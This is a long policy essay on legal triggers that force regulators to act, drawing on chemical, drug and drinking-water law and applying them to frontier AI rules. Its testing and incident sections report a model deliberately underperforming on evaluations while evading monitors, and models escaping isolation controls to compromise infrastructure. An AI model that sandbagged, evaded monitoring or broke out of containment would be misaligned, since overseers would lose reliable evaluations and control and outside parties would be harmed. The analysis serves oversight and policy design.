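### A duty to decide either way

Under section 4(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a committee drawn from several federal agencies recommends chemicals for safety testing and may designate up to 50 at a time for a response from the EPA. According to the EPA (1982), it must then, within 12 months, either begin a rulemaking to require tests or publish its reasons for not requiring them.

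The committee triggers the deadline, so the EPA cannot prevent the duty from arising. Section 4(f) lacked this protection. It also required the EPA to either act or publish a finding, but only after information "indicates to the Administrator" that the threshold may be met. In the formaldehyde case, the EPA denied that the threshold had been met, so it never published a finding that the risk was "not unreasonable".

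Section 4(e) eventually produced answers. The EPA missed its first deadlines, and the NRDC sued. By 1984 the agency was working through the list, and in one notice the EPA (1984) removed 22 chemicals because it had responded to the committee about them. A response did not have to be a rule requiring tests, and for many chemicals the agency had accepted manufacturers' promises to test voluntarily and cited those promises as its reason for not requiring tests. Later that year, a federal court in New York held that such agreements did not satisfy the Act.

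Here is the same duty for AI:

> Within 90 days after an independent evaluator reports that a frontier model may be able to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, the Secretary shall either restrict public access to the model or publish a finding, with reasons, that it cannot give such help.

A Secretary who had to either restrict a model or publish reasons for refusing could not use incomplete evidence as an excuse to leave the question undecided. Opponents could challenge a published refusal, and a court could compare its reasons with the record. But when tests are inconclusive, the Secretary would have to either restrict a model that may be harmless or publish reassurance that the evidence doesn't support. Publishing the reassurance will often be easier, unless the statute also provides that doubt counts against release.

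### Making the developer prove safety

An American agency that wants to restrict something usually has to prove its case. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's limit on benzene, which causes leukemia. Four justices wrote that the agency had to show that long-term exposure more likely than not presented a significant risk. OSHA had refused to estimate risks in numbers before the ruling, but afterwards it had to show a significant risk before proposing stricter limits, according to *Statutory Authority Regulating Carcinogens* (1987), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

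US drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. Nobody may sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, and the FDA must refuse if the company's tests "do not show that such drug is safe". So when safety is uncertain, the drug stays off the market without the FDA having to prove harm.

Thalidomide shows why it matters what happens if a regulator does not act. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in September 1960. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she found the safety data inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which stopped the drug from going on sale automatically. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. By the time Merrell gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad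 had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the law that year so that a drug could not go on sale without the FDA's express approval.

The chemicals law went through a similar change much later. Under the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices*, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. Until 2016, the company could go ahead if the EPA did nothing in that time. Now the EPA must reach a determination first. If the information is "insufficient to permit a reasoned evaluation", it must issue an order restricting the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. The EPA must therefore act when it cannot judge the risk, whereas *Massachusetts v. EPA* accepts that inability as an excuse for waiting.

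Congress can also settle a scientific argument in advance. The Delaney clause of 1958 provides that no food additive "shall be deemed to be safe if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. The maker of a food additive therefore can't avoid the clause by arguing, as Todhunter did about formaldehyde, that an effect on rats might be weak evidence of an effect on people.

The legislature may settle the argument wrongly. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after tests found bladder tumors in rats. Dieters and diabetics protested, and Congress blocked the ban within months. Scientists later found that the process that caused the tumors in rats does not occur in people.

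An AI version of the rule would read, "No developer may release a frontier model until the Secretary finds, from capability evaluations, that the model cannot give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon." This is the strongest of the six devices when evidence is missing, especially when the developer holds most of it, because a developer that wants to sell its model has a strong reason to pay for the tests.

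However, it does not tell the Secretary how much testing is enough. A drug trial can count injuries among patients, whereas tests of a model may miss a dangerous capability. Developers already face this problem, and add safeguards to a model when they cannot rule out such a capability. No capable model will qualify if the Secretary demands certainty, but the burden of proof means little if a few failed attempts to find the capability are enough. The legislature would have to specify the tests, or at least who chooses them.

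### Forbidding the regulator to withdraw a finding

The next administration may still reverse a finding made under any of these clauses. The dispute over perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel and fireworks, involved a law that prevents such reversals. Perchlorate can disrupt the thyroid and, as a result, a baby's brain development.

The Safe Drinking Water Act gives the EPA wide discretion at the start. The agency chooses which contaminants to consider, then decides whether each one may harm health, whether it occurs often enough and at high enough levels to be a concern, and whether, "in the sole judgment of the Administrator", regulation offers a meaningful opportunity to reduce the risk. Once the agency determines that all three conditions hold, it "shall" propose a limit within 24 months and issue a final one within another 18.

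The EPA made that determination for perchlorate in February 2011. As the law required, it consulted its Science Advisory Board, which recommended a better model of how perchlorate in pregnant women affects their children. According to the EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulation for Perchlorate* (2026), developing the model was a "time-intensive effort", and the agency then put it through two peer reviews. The deadline for a proposal passed in 2013. The NRDC sued in 2016 and obtained a court-approved agreement with new deadlines.

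In 2020, the EPA withdrew the 2011 determination instead of issuing a limit. Under the new model, the EPA's levels of concern had risen from 1–47 micrograms per liter to 18–90, and newer data showed less perchlorate in the water. The Act requires the EPA to use the "best available" science, and the agency argued that, based on that science, it was no longer allowed to regulate perchlorate.

In 2023, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA could not withdraw its decision to regulate perchlorate in drinking water. Judge David Sentelle wrote for the majority that an agency told it "shall" regulate cannot decide that it "shall not". The EPA could use new science to change the limit, but not to reconsider whether to have one.

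Judge Pan disagreed about the law. She pointed out that the Act expressly forbids the EPA to weaken a limit it has already issued but does not mention withdrawing a determination, so Congress evidently knew how to prohibit withdrawal. She also thought it absurd to make water systems pay to test for a substance that the EPA no longer believed it should regulate.

Pan would still have struck down the withdrawal because of how the EPA had handled the evidence. To update its national survey, the agency had used new data only from California and Massachusetts, the two states that had since set their own limits on perchlorate. California alone accounted for 320 of the 540 samples in which the original survey had detected perchlorate. Pan called the result biased. Her objection is probably the best practical argument for the majority's rule. An agency that may withdraw a finding when the science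 changes has some control over which science it updates, and a court may need years to resolve a challenge to its choices.

The EPA reluctantly resumed work, and in January 2026 it proposed a health goal for perchlorate of 20 micrograms per liter and asked for comments on an enforceable limit of 20, 40 or 80. It also wrote in the proposal that the benefits would not justify the costs, that the statutory conditions no longer appeared to hold, and that it was acting because of the court's decision. Bloomberg Law covered the proposal under the headline *EPA Protests Its Own Proposal to Limit Perchlorate in Water* (2026). In March, the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, asked the EPA to withdraw the proposal (*Advocacy Calls on EPA to Withdraw Proposed Perchlorate Standards*, 2026).

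According to the EPA's *Perchlorate in Drinking Water*, the agency must sign a final rule by May 21, 2027, more than 16 years after it decided to regulate perchlorate. The bar preserved the duty to regulate through several administrations but did not make anyone act quickly. It also leaves room for a weak rule. The highest limit under consideration, 80 micrograms per liter, is not far below the 90 that the EPA in 2019 linked to a three-point drop in average IQ in the most sensitive group.

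An agency may hesitate to make a finding it can't take back. Between 1996, when Congress adopted the current scheme, and 2020, perchlorate was the only contaminant the EPA determined to regulate under it. Other causes surely contributed, and no court had ruled before 2023 that these determinations were irrevocable. Still, a drafter who makes a finding irrevocable should not leave it to an official's "sole judgment".

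In an AI statute, the bar could read:

> After the Secretary publishes a final finding that a frontier model can substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the Secretary may revise the restriction as evidence changes but may not withdraw the finding.

This clause deals with doubts raised after the decision, whether sincere or merely convenient. It might not stop an agency from arguing that it never had the legal power to make the finding, the argument the EPA used to justify repealing its greenhouse gas finding in 2026. It also provides no remedy for a finding that was wrong, which is a more pressing problem for AI than for drinking water. For example, an evaluator might discover within weeks that a faulty scoring program had made a harmless model look dangerous. A better clause would allow withdrawal only after an independent evaluator had corrected the fault, repeated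 the tests and published the opposite result.

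## Which facts about an AI system could set off a legal duty?

Legislators could tie a duty to the computing power behind a model, its developer's spending or revenue, its results on capability evaluations, a danger threshold in the developer's own safety policy, a safety incident, or an independent evaluator's conclusion. The facts that are easiest to check are generally the weakest indicators of danger. A statute can partly address this problem by using an easily checked fact, such as computing power, to trigger tests, and the test results to trigger safeguards. Legislators would still have to decide what should happen when the tests are inconclusive, as they often are for the most capable models.

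| Trigger fact | Who holds the evidence | How fast | How a developer could game it | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and its cloud provider | Before training starts, as an estimate | Stop just below the line and improve the model in other ways | Loosely |
| Spending or revenue | The developer's accountants | Quarterly or yearly | Move costs or sales to another company | Poorly |
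| Capability evaluation | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer | Quickly for sets of questions, months for laboratory studies | Test halfheartedly, or train the model to score low | Well, if the test resembles the real task |
| Developer's declared threshold | The developer | As soon as the developer decides | Set the threshold high, or revise it | Only as well as the threshold does |
| Safety incident | The developer and the victims | Minutes to months after the event | Fail to look, or fail to report | Yes, but late |
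| Independent evaluator's conclusion | The evaluator, if the developer gives it access | Weeks or months | Pick a friendly evaluator, or limit its access | As well as its tests do |

### Computing power and money

A legal duty could be triggered by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers have to plan it in advance, and a regulator can check their figures against a cloud provider's records. Applying this trigger doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is dangerous. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold.

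Compute measures how much effort went into a model, and a more efficient algorithm can produce the same abilities with less compute. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) therefore proposes two compute thresholds. Binding rules would cover every developer training a model above 10^26 FLOP, and regulators could add individual projects between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, such as a model built for advanced cyber operations. The proposal borrows from American banking law, which lets the Federal Reserve choose which banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets face extra requirements.

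This would catch some dangerous models below the upper line, but only if the regulator chose to use it. A drafter who expects a reluctant regulator could instead cover every project above the lower line and require the regulator to publish a finding to exempt one.

A company's revenue is a worse guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company could make a dangerous model by modifying one that anybody can download, while a large one might earn billions from a harmless product. Revenue is mainly useful for sparing small firms from paperwork they can't afford.

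In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill that used training compute as the first of several triggers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, clause by clause in *RTFB*. Models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would start out as "low-concern" and face no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of several listed benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the developer would have to report it and stop training. The model would then be "high-concern", and the developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. A higher tier would bring more countermeasures.

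This trigger is nearly automatic up to the 80% score, because the duty to stop doesn't depend on persuading an official. Officials would have discretion over permits, scoring each application on factors such as the applicant's reputation and its ability to forecast its model's capabilities. Mowshowitz liked many of the criteria but objected that a developer could spend a fortune on a model without knowing what would earn approval. He wanted more of the criteria written as firm requirements, and thought the 10^24 line was too low. The bill also told the new agency to review its high-concern thresholds every year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz said the agency should also have to remove unnecessary ones.

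### If-then commitments

The bill's monthly tests resemble a promise that AI companies had already begun to make. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays deployment or development if the safeguards aren't ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), by Holden Karnofsky, gives an example. Suppose a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, and if it could not do both, it should not even keep the model.

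Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create "forcing functions": if a company's policy forbade it to train a more capable model without certain safeguards, its staff would work on those safeguards more urgently. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. By September 2024, sixteen companies had announced plans for similar policies.

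These policies include a trigger fact and a required action, two of the four parts of a statutory trigger. But the company itself decides whether the trigger fact exists, and the policy imposes no legal consequence if the company fails to act.

In 2024, critics of a California bill called SB 1047 demanded "evidence-based" AI policy. Transformer, a newsletter, replied that if-then rules are evidence-based, since they restrict nobody until a model shows a dangerous capability. But it thought it was too early to write specific if-then rules into law, because too little was known about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and how to make models that have them safe. It preferred a law that required companies to write their own commitments and keep them. It warned that waiting for a model to show a dangerous capability before legislating could take another two years.

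Legislators have since done roughly what Transformer advocated. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice now call on frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices line up with the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

Some of the reasons for going no further have weakened more than others. Anthropic and OpenAI now watch for roughly the same biological capability, which is the ability to help people with only basic training. Working safeguards against it exist, and Anthropic says it has run them since May 2025 at reasonable cost. The 2024 argument still holds for more capable models. Anthropic doubts that it could meet its old policy's higher standards alone, and it cites a RAND report that describes the strongest level of security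 for model weights as "currently not possible".

Testing has arguably become harder. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, because models were clearly close to them but it was unclear whether they had crossed them.

### When a developer cannot rule out danger

When Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these protections make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold, but Anthropic applied the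 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 standard.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. Its threshold for "High" biological capability was that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but treated it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 and gave the same reason.

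OpenAI's framework calls a model "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. It released Astra two days later, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

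These companies treated their inability to judge the danger as a reason to act, as the EPA must under the 2016 rules for new chemicals. OpenAI needed 25 more days to settle the question about Astra, but the first precautions were already in place. A statute could adopt the same rule:

> A developer shall apply the safeguards listed in this Act before releasing a frontier model, unless capability evaluations rule out that the model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. If the developer has not applied the safeguards, the Secretary shall order it to do so within 14 days.

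The "cannot rule out" wording works best when the consequence is moderate. In all these cases the company still released its model, with restrictions. If being unable to rule out a capability had barred the company from selling the model, its staff would probably have been as reluctant to report doubt as the EPA was to list toxic air pollutants. The legislature would also have to specify how much testing is enough to rule out a capability.

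### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

A legislature could instead use the developer's own announcement as the trigger. When a company declares that its model has reached a threshold in its published policy, the regulator would have to act. The regulator could hardly claim scientific doubt about a danger the developer had admitted, just as the EPA could not avoid listing lead after conceding that lead was harmful. The trigger would also be fast. OpenAI, for example, published its August conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it.

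The weakness of these policies is that the companies that write them can also change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and had revised the new one four times by July.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do, and to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic now presents its more demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For models that could largely automate AI research, it promises to delay development if necessary when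 it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. Elsewhere it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI thought it better to be honest about this than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

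In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* otherwise forbids deploying a High model until the company has sufficiently minimized the risk, and it also requires safeguards during development for a Critical model. OpenAI followed those rules with Astra, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change to cover training more fully.

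The competition argument supports a statutory trigger better than it supports weaker promises, because a law can bind every developer in a country at once. Anthropic nearly agrees in its policy, where it suggests that third parties should decide which developers must prove their models safe and whether the proof is good enough.

A law that used developers' declared thresholds would still treat similar models differently. For biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. According to AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Ayobami points out that Meta's highest level applies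 only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and fall well short of Meta's.

The comparison year in OpenAI's wording is worth copying because a fixed baseline counts the small increases that add up over successive releases. If a regulator instead measures a model's help against whatever people can already get, including last month's models, each release may add only a little, and none may ever count as "substantial".

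Thresholds also tend to move as models approach them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a list written in 2020, under which developers would pause if an AI behaved deceptively or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and no general pause followed. In October 2024 Anthropic changed its threshold for a model that can copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint", which triggers more testing but doesn't automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the original threshold was too cautious, which may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer changed a threshold because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient. A statute that relies on declared thresholds should therefore hold each model to the policy in force when its training began.

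### How far can a regulator trust the tests?

One way to test whether a model is dangerous is to give untrained people a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, with and without the model's help. The Carnegie Endowment says this is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model to learn where advice matters most, then use the results to build quicker tests. Usually they ask the model biology questions instead. These are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing them doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

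Quick biology tests could support a case that the risk was low as long as models failed them. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of these tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A legal duty that depends on one would keep applying to models that have already been surpassed, unless the statute presumes that a finding about one model also applies to its more capable successors.

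Cybersecurity tests give quicker answers but become less reliable over time. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that too, and used two previously unknown flaws. A statute that triggered a duty at 80% on ExploitBench would have correctly covered Astra, but it would probably also cover every strong model that followed, including any that had only memorized the answers.

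A low score can also mislead. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. In other tests, Astra respected security restrictions more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found the underperformance largely by instructing the model to hide. But a developer that wanted a low score could give the same instruction.

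Some invented numbers show how such errors affect a trigger. Suppose developers produce 200 frontier models, of which 20 can really give substantial help with a biological weapon. A test flags 80% of the dangerous models (its hit rate) and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). It raises 34 alarms: 16 for dangerous models and 18 for harmless ones. Four dangerous models pass. The other rows change one assumption each:

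| Assumption | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 16 | 4 | 18 | 47% |
| Stricter test (95% hit rate, 30% false alarms) | 19 | 1 | 54 | 26% |
| Models hide their ability (40% hit rate) | 8 | 12 | 18 | 31% |
| Half of all models are dangerous | 80 | 20 | 10 | 89% |

Most of the original test's alarms are false, which a regulator could use as an excuse for not acting, even though the test would catch four in five dangerous models. The stricter test has an even higher share of false alarms, but it misses only one dangerous model. Using the stricter test makes sense if an alarm leads to tighter security and a better test, since 54 developers of harmless models would lose only some time and money. It makes much less sense if an alarm takes a model off the market.

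Karnofsky recommends a "buffer" for a similar reason, so that safeguards apply when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present. Anthropic's first policy set its buffer at a factor of six, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science could not support one that precise.

Nobody knows how often the tests catch dangerous models, because there is no collection of models known to be dangerous to check them against. An evaluator could get a partial estimate by training a model to conceal some harmless skill and seeing whether the testers find it. A statute could require such checks every year, and a stricter passing score when the testers do badly.

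### Incidents and outside evaluators

Tying a legal duty to an incident avoids arguments about what a model might be able to do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in July 2026, when models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A duty triggered by unauthorized access to another organization's computers would have applied at once. A duty tied to OpenAI's Critical threshold would not have applied, because OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical.

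OpenAI voluntarily paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28.

An incident trigger works for dangers that are preceded by smaller accidents, but a biological attack might come without any. The trigger also rewards developers for not looking for incidents, because the first evidence is often in their own logs. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor every training run that used tools. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags a problem, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A competitor could save that money by not monitoring and truthfully report that it had seen no incidents. The law would therefore have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

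If an independent evaluator's report triggers the duty, the regulator can't dispute that the duty has begun, because the report, like the union member's complaint in the labor election law, either has or hasn't arrived. But the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model properly, and a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can look for a lenient one. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company and calls for published comments from the reviewers it does use within 30 days. It requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a company report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The policy also states that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for this kind of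 work.

Ayobami would have the government accredit the auditors and review their reports. If an evaluation is to trigger a legal duty, the regulator should also assign the evaluator to the developer, and the statute should set the question and the deadline. The statute should allow the evaluator to answer only that the model has the capability, that it does not, or that the evaluator cannot rule it out. An evaluator denied the access it needs should have to answer that it cannot rule the capability out. That answer would require the same safeguards as a finding that the model has the capability, so the developer would gain nothing by withholding evidence.

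## Do statutory deadlines make agencies act?

Statutory deadlines speed agencies up by a few months on average, but agencies miss more than half of them. Deadlines are more useful as grounds for a lawsuit, because agencies meet court-ordered deadlines much more often than those set by Congress. A judge may also take a short deadline as a sign that Congress wanted a decision even if some scientific questions remained open. The main drawback of deadlines is that they can make agencies rush.

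### How often agencies are late

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) compiles data on federal rulemakings from 1988 to 2003. About 8% of the rulemakings had a statutory deadline, and agencies met 27% of those deadlines, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) notes that agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant rules.

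The deadlines still had some effect, which Gersen and O'Connell call modest. The average rulemaking took 511 days, and rulemakings with a deadline took around 100 days less than those without one, other things being equal.

The effect of a deadline may be smaller still for an agency that doesn't want to act. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers laws from 1995 to 2014, shows that Congress sets deadlines more often when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The agency's leaders then tend to want what Congress wants, so some of the extra speed may come from political agreement. An action-forcing trigger is meant for a regulator that disagrees with Congress, so it may not produce that part of the speedup.

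Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, found a better record, with agencies meeting 47% of 2,684 deadlines between 1995 and 2014. He counted generously, treating a temporary rule as a finished one and, if an agency reported only the month, assuming that it acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. His data also leave out most of the years before 1995, when he thinks compliance was below 21%.

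Estimates of how often the EPA meets statutory deadlines vary widely. In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute, a nonprofit, found that the EPA had met about 14% of the deadlines in environmental laws. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that the EPA had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. But in Atherley's data the EPA met 64.5% of its deadlines, the highest rate among the ten agencies with the most deadlines.

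| Count | Deadlines | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental and Energy Study Institute, 1985 | Environmental laws | About 14% |
| GAO, 2005 | 338 actions under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments | 24% |
| Gersen and O'Connell, 2008 | Federal rules, 1988–2003 | 27% |
| Atherley, 2015 | 2,684 deadlines from Congress, 1995–2014 | 47% |
| Atherley, 2015 | Almost 600 deadlines from courts, 1995–2014 | Nearly 80% |

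The last row is the most encouraging, but partly because judges often adopt a schedule that the agency has proposed or agreed to in a settlement, and by then the agency may have done much of the work. More than 500 of the court deadlines also applied to just two agencies, the EPA and the Interior Department. Still, five of the six agency offices that Atherley compared met court deadlines considerably more often than statutory ones. The EPA's air office met 90% of its court deadlines.

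### Schedules that Congress set too fast

Congress is partly to blame for missed deadlines. After the 2008 financial crisis, it told regulators to write more than 400 rules on very short schedules. By May 2023, they had written 224, according to Wu.

Congress had made a similar mistake with drinking water. In 1986, frustrated with the EPA's slow pace, it ordered the agency to set limits for 83 contaminants within three years and for 25 more every three years after that. The EPA soon fell behind, and water systems complained about the cost of testing for substances they rarely found.

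In 1996 Congress dropped the quota. The EPA now has to decide, for at least five contaminants every five years, whether to regulate each one. In its first two rounds, in 2003 and 2008, it considered 20 contaminants and decided to regulate none of them. Those decisions met the new requirement, whereas the old schedule had required more rules than the EPA could write.

The 2016 rewrite of the chemicals law set deadlines for each stage of the work. The EPA gets three years, plus a possible six-month extension, to evaluate the risks of a chemical already in use. It began its first ten evaluations on time in December 2016 but finished nine of them late. Its evaluation of formaldehyde was due no later than June 2023, and the agency completed it at the end of 2024.

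The EPA also has 90 days to review a new chemical, and GAO found in 2023 that it typically met that deadline less than 10% of the time. But a company cannot legally make a new chemical until the EPA decides, so a delay keeps its product off the market and gives it a reason to complain. When the EPA is late reviewing a chemical already in use, the manufacturer can usually keep selling it. Similarly, if an agency were late with a decision on an AI model that was already public, the developer could usually keep offering it.

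### Deadlines for AI duties

Federal agencies have already missed deadlines for work on AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) searched public records in late 2022 for evidence that the government had carried out 45 requirements from the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders. They could confirm that it had carried out about 27% of them, and they found no clear evidence either way for more than half.

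The Act contained four duties with deadlines, and the government met none of them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, was supposed to issue guidance on buying and using AI by October 2021, and agencies had until April 2022 to publish plans for following it. OMB had not issued the guidance by the time of the search, which also delayed the agencies' plans.

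One of the executive orders also led to a requirement that agencies publish plans for regulating AI by a deadline. Of the 41 agencies that probably had to comply, five had published a plan, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan.

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of experts, weak leadership and vague instructions. Most of these duties concerned the government's own affairs, so the results are only indirect evidence of how it would regulate companies. The dated tasks in the executive orders fared better than the undated ones.

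Agencies did much better under a later White House directive. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reports that by October 2024, 86% of 35 large agencies had filed plans for their own use of AI or stated that they did not use it. The comparison is rough because the two groups of agencies differ, but pressure from the White House probably explains much of the improvement. A regulator won't face that pressure if the president opposes the duty, so somebody will have to sue to enforce it.

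### Taking a late agency to court

Section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act provides that courts "shall" compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, the action must be discrete and legally required. A decision due on a fixed date easily qualifies. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024) notes that the Supreme Court used a missed statutory deadline as an example of a failure that people can sue over.

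If Congress has set no deadline, most courts decide whether a delay is unreasonable by weighing six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. The plaintiffs wanted the Federal Communications Commission to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds for alleged overcharges. The commission had taken about five years. The D.C. Circuit listed the factors and then declined to order a decision, mainly because the commission promised to hurry. Applied to a late security rule for frontier models, the factors might work like this:

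| What the judge considers | A late security rule for frontier models |
|---|---|
| Is the length of the delay reasonable? | A delay of more than two or three years often looks unreasonable |
| Did Congress indicate a timetable? | A missed statutory deadline counts against the regulator |
| Does the delay threaten health and welfare, or only money? | The risk of a biological attack favors the plaintiff |
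| Would an order disrupt more important work? | The regulator will say that it would |
| Whom does the delay harm, and how badly? | This usually favors the plaintiff if the third factor does |
| Did the agency act in bad faith? | The plaintiff need not prove it, but proof helps |

Lawsuits over agency delay are hard to predict. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit ruled that three years was too long for OSHA to leave workers exposed to ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, and gave the agency 30 days to propose a rule. A union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned OSHA in 1993 about hexavalent chromium, an industrial compound that is dangerous to inhale, and sued four years later. But in 1998 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled for the agency, partly because the science was uncertain and the subject highly technical.

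Public Citizen sued again in 2002 and won. OSHA agreed to propose a rule by October 2004 and finish it by February 2006, and Atherley reports that it met both dates. The court case produced a rule in a little over three years, after nearly a decade in which little happened. With a statutory deadline, the plaintiffs could have argued in 1997 that Congress had already decided how long OSHA could study the question.

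Even then, they might not have won automatically, because the appeals courts disagree about whether a judge must order an agency to act once it has missed a deadline. The Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, holds that the judge must. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Interior Department had missed its deadline for protecting the habitat of the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish. The department blamed a backlog, which Congress had caused by freezing the relevant spending for 13 months. The court replied that "shall" in the statute means "shall". The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, takes the same view.

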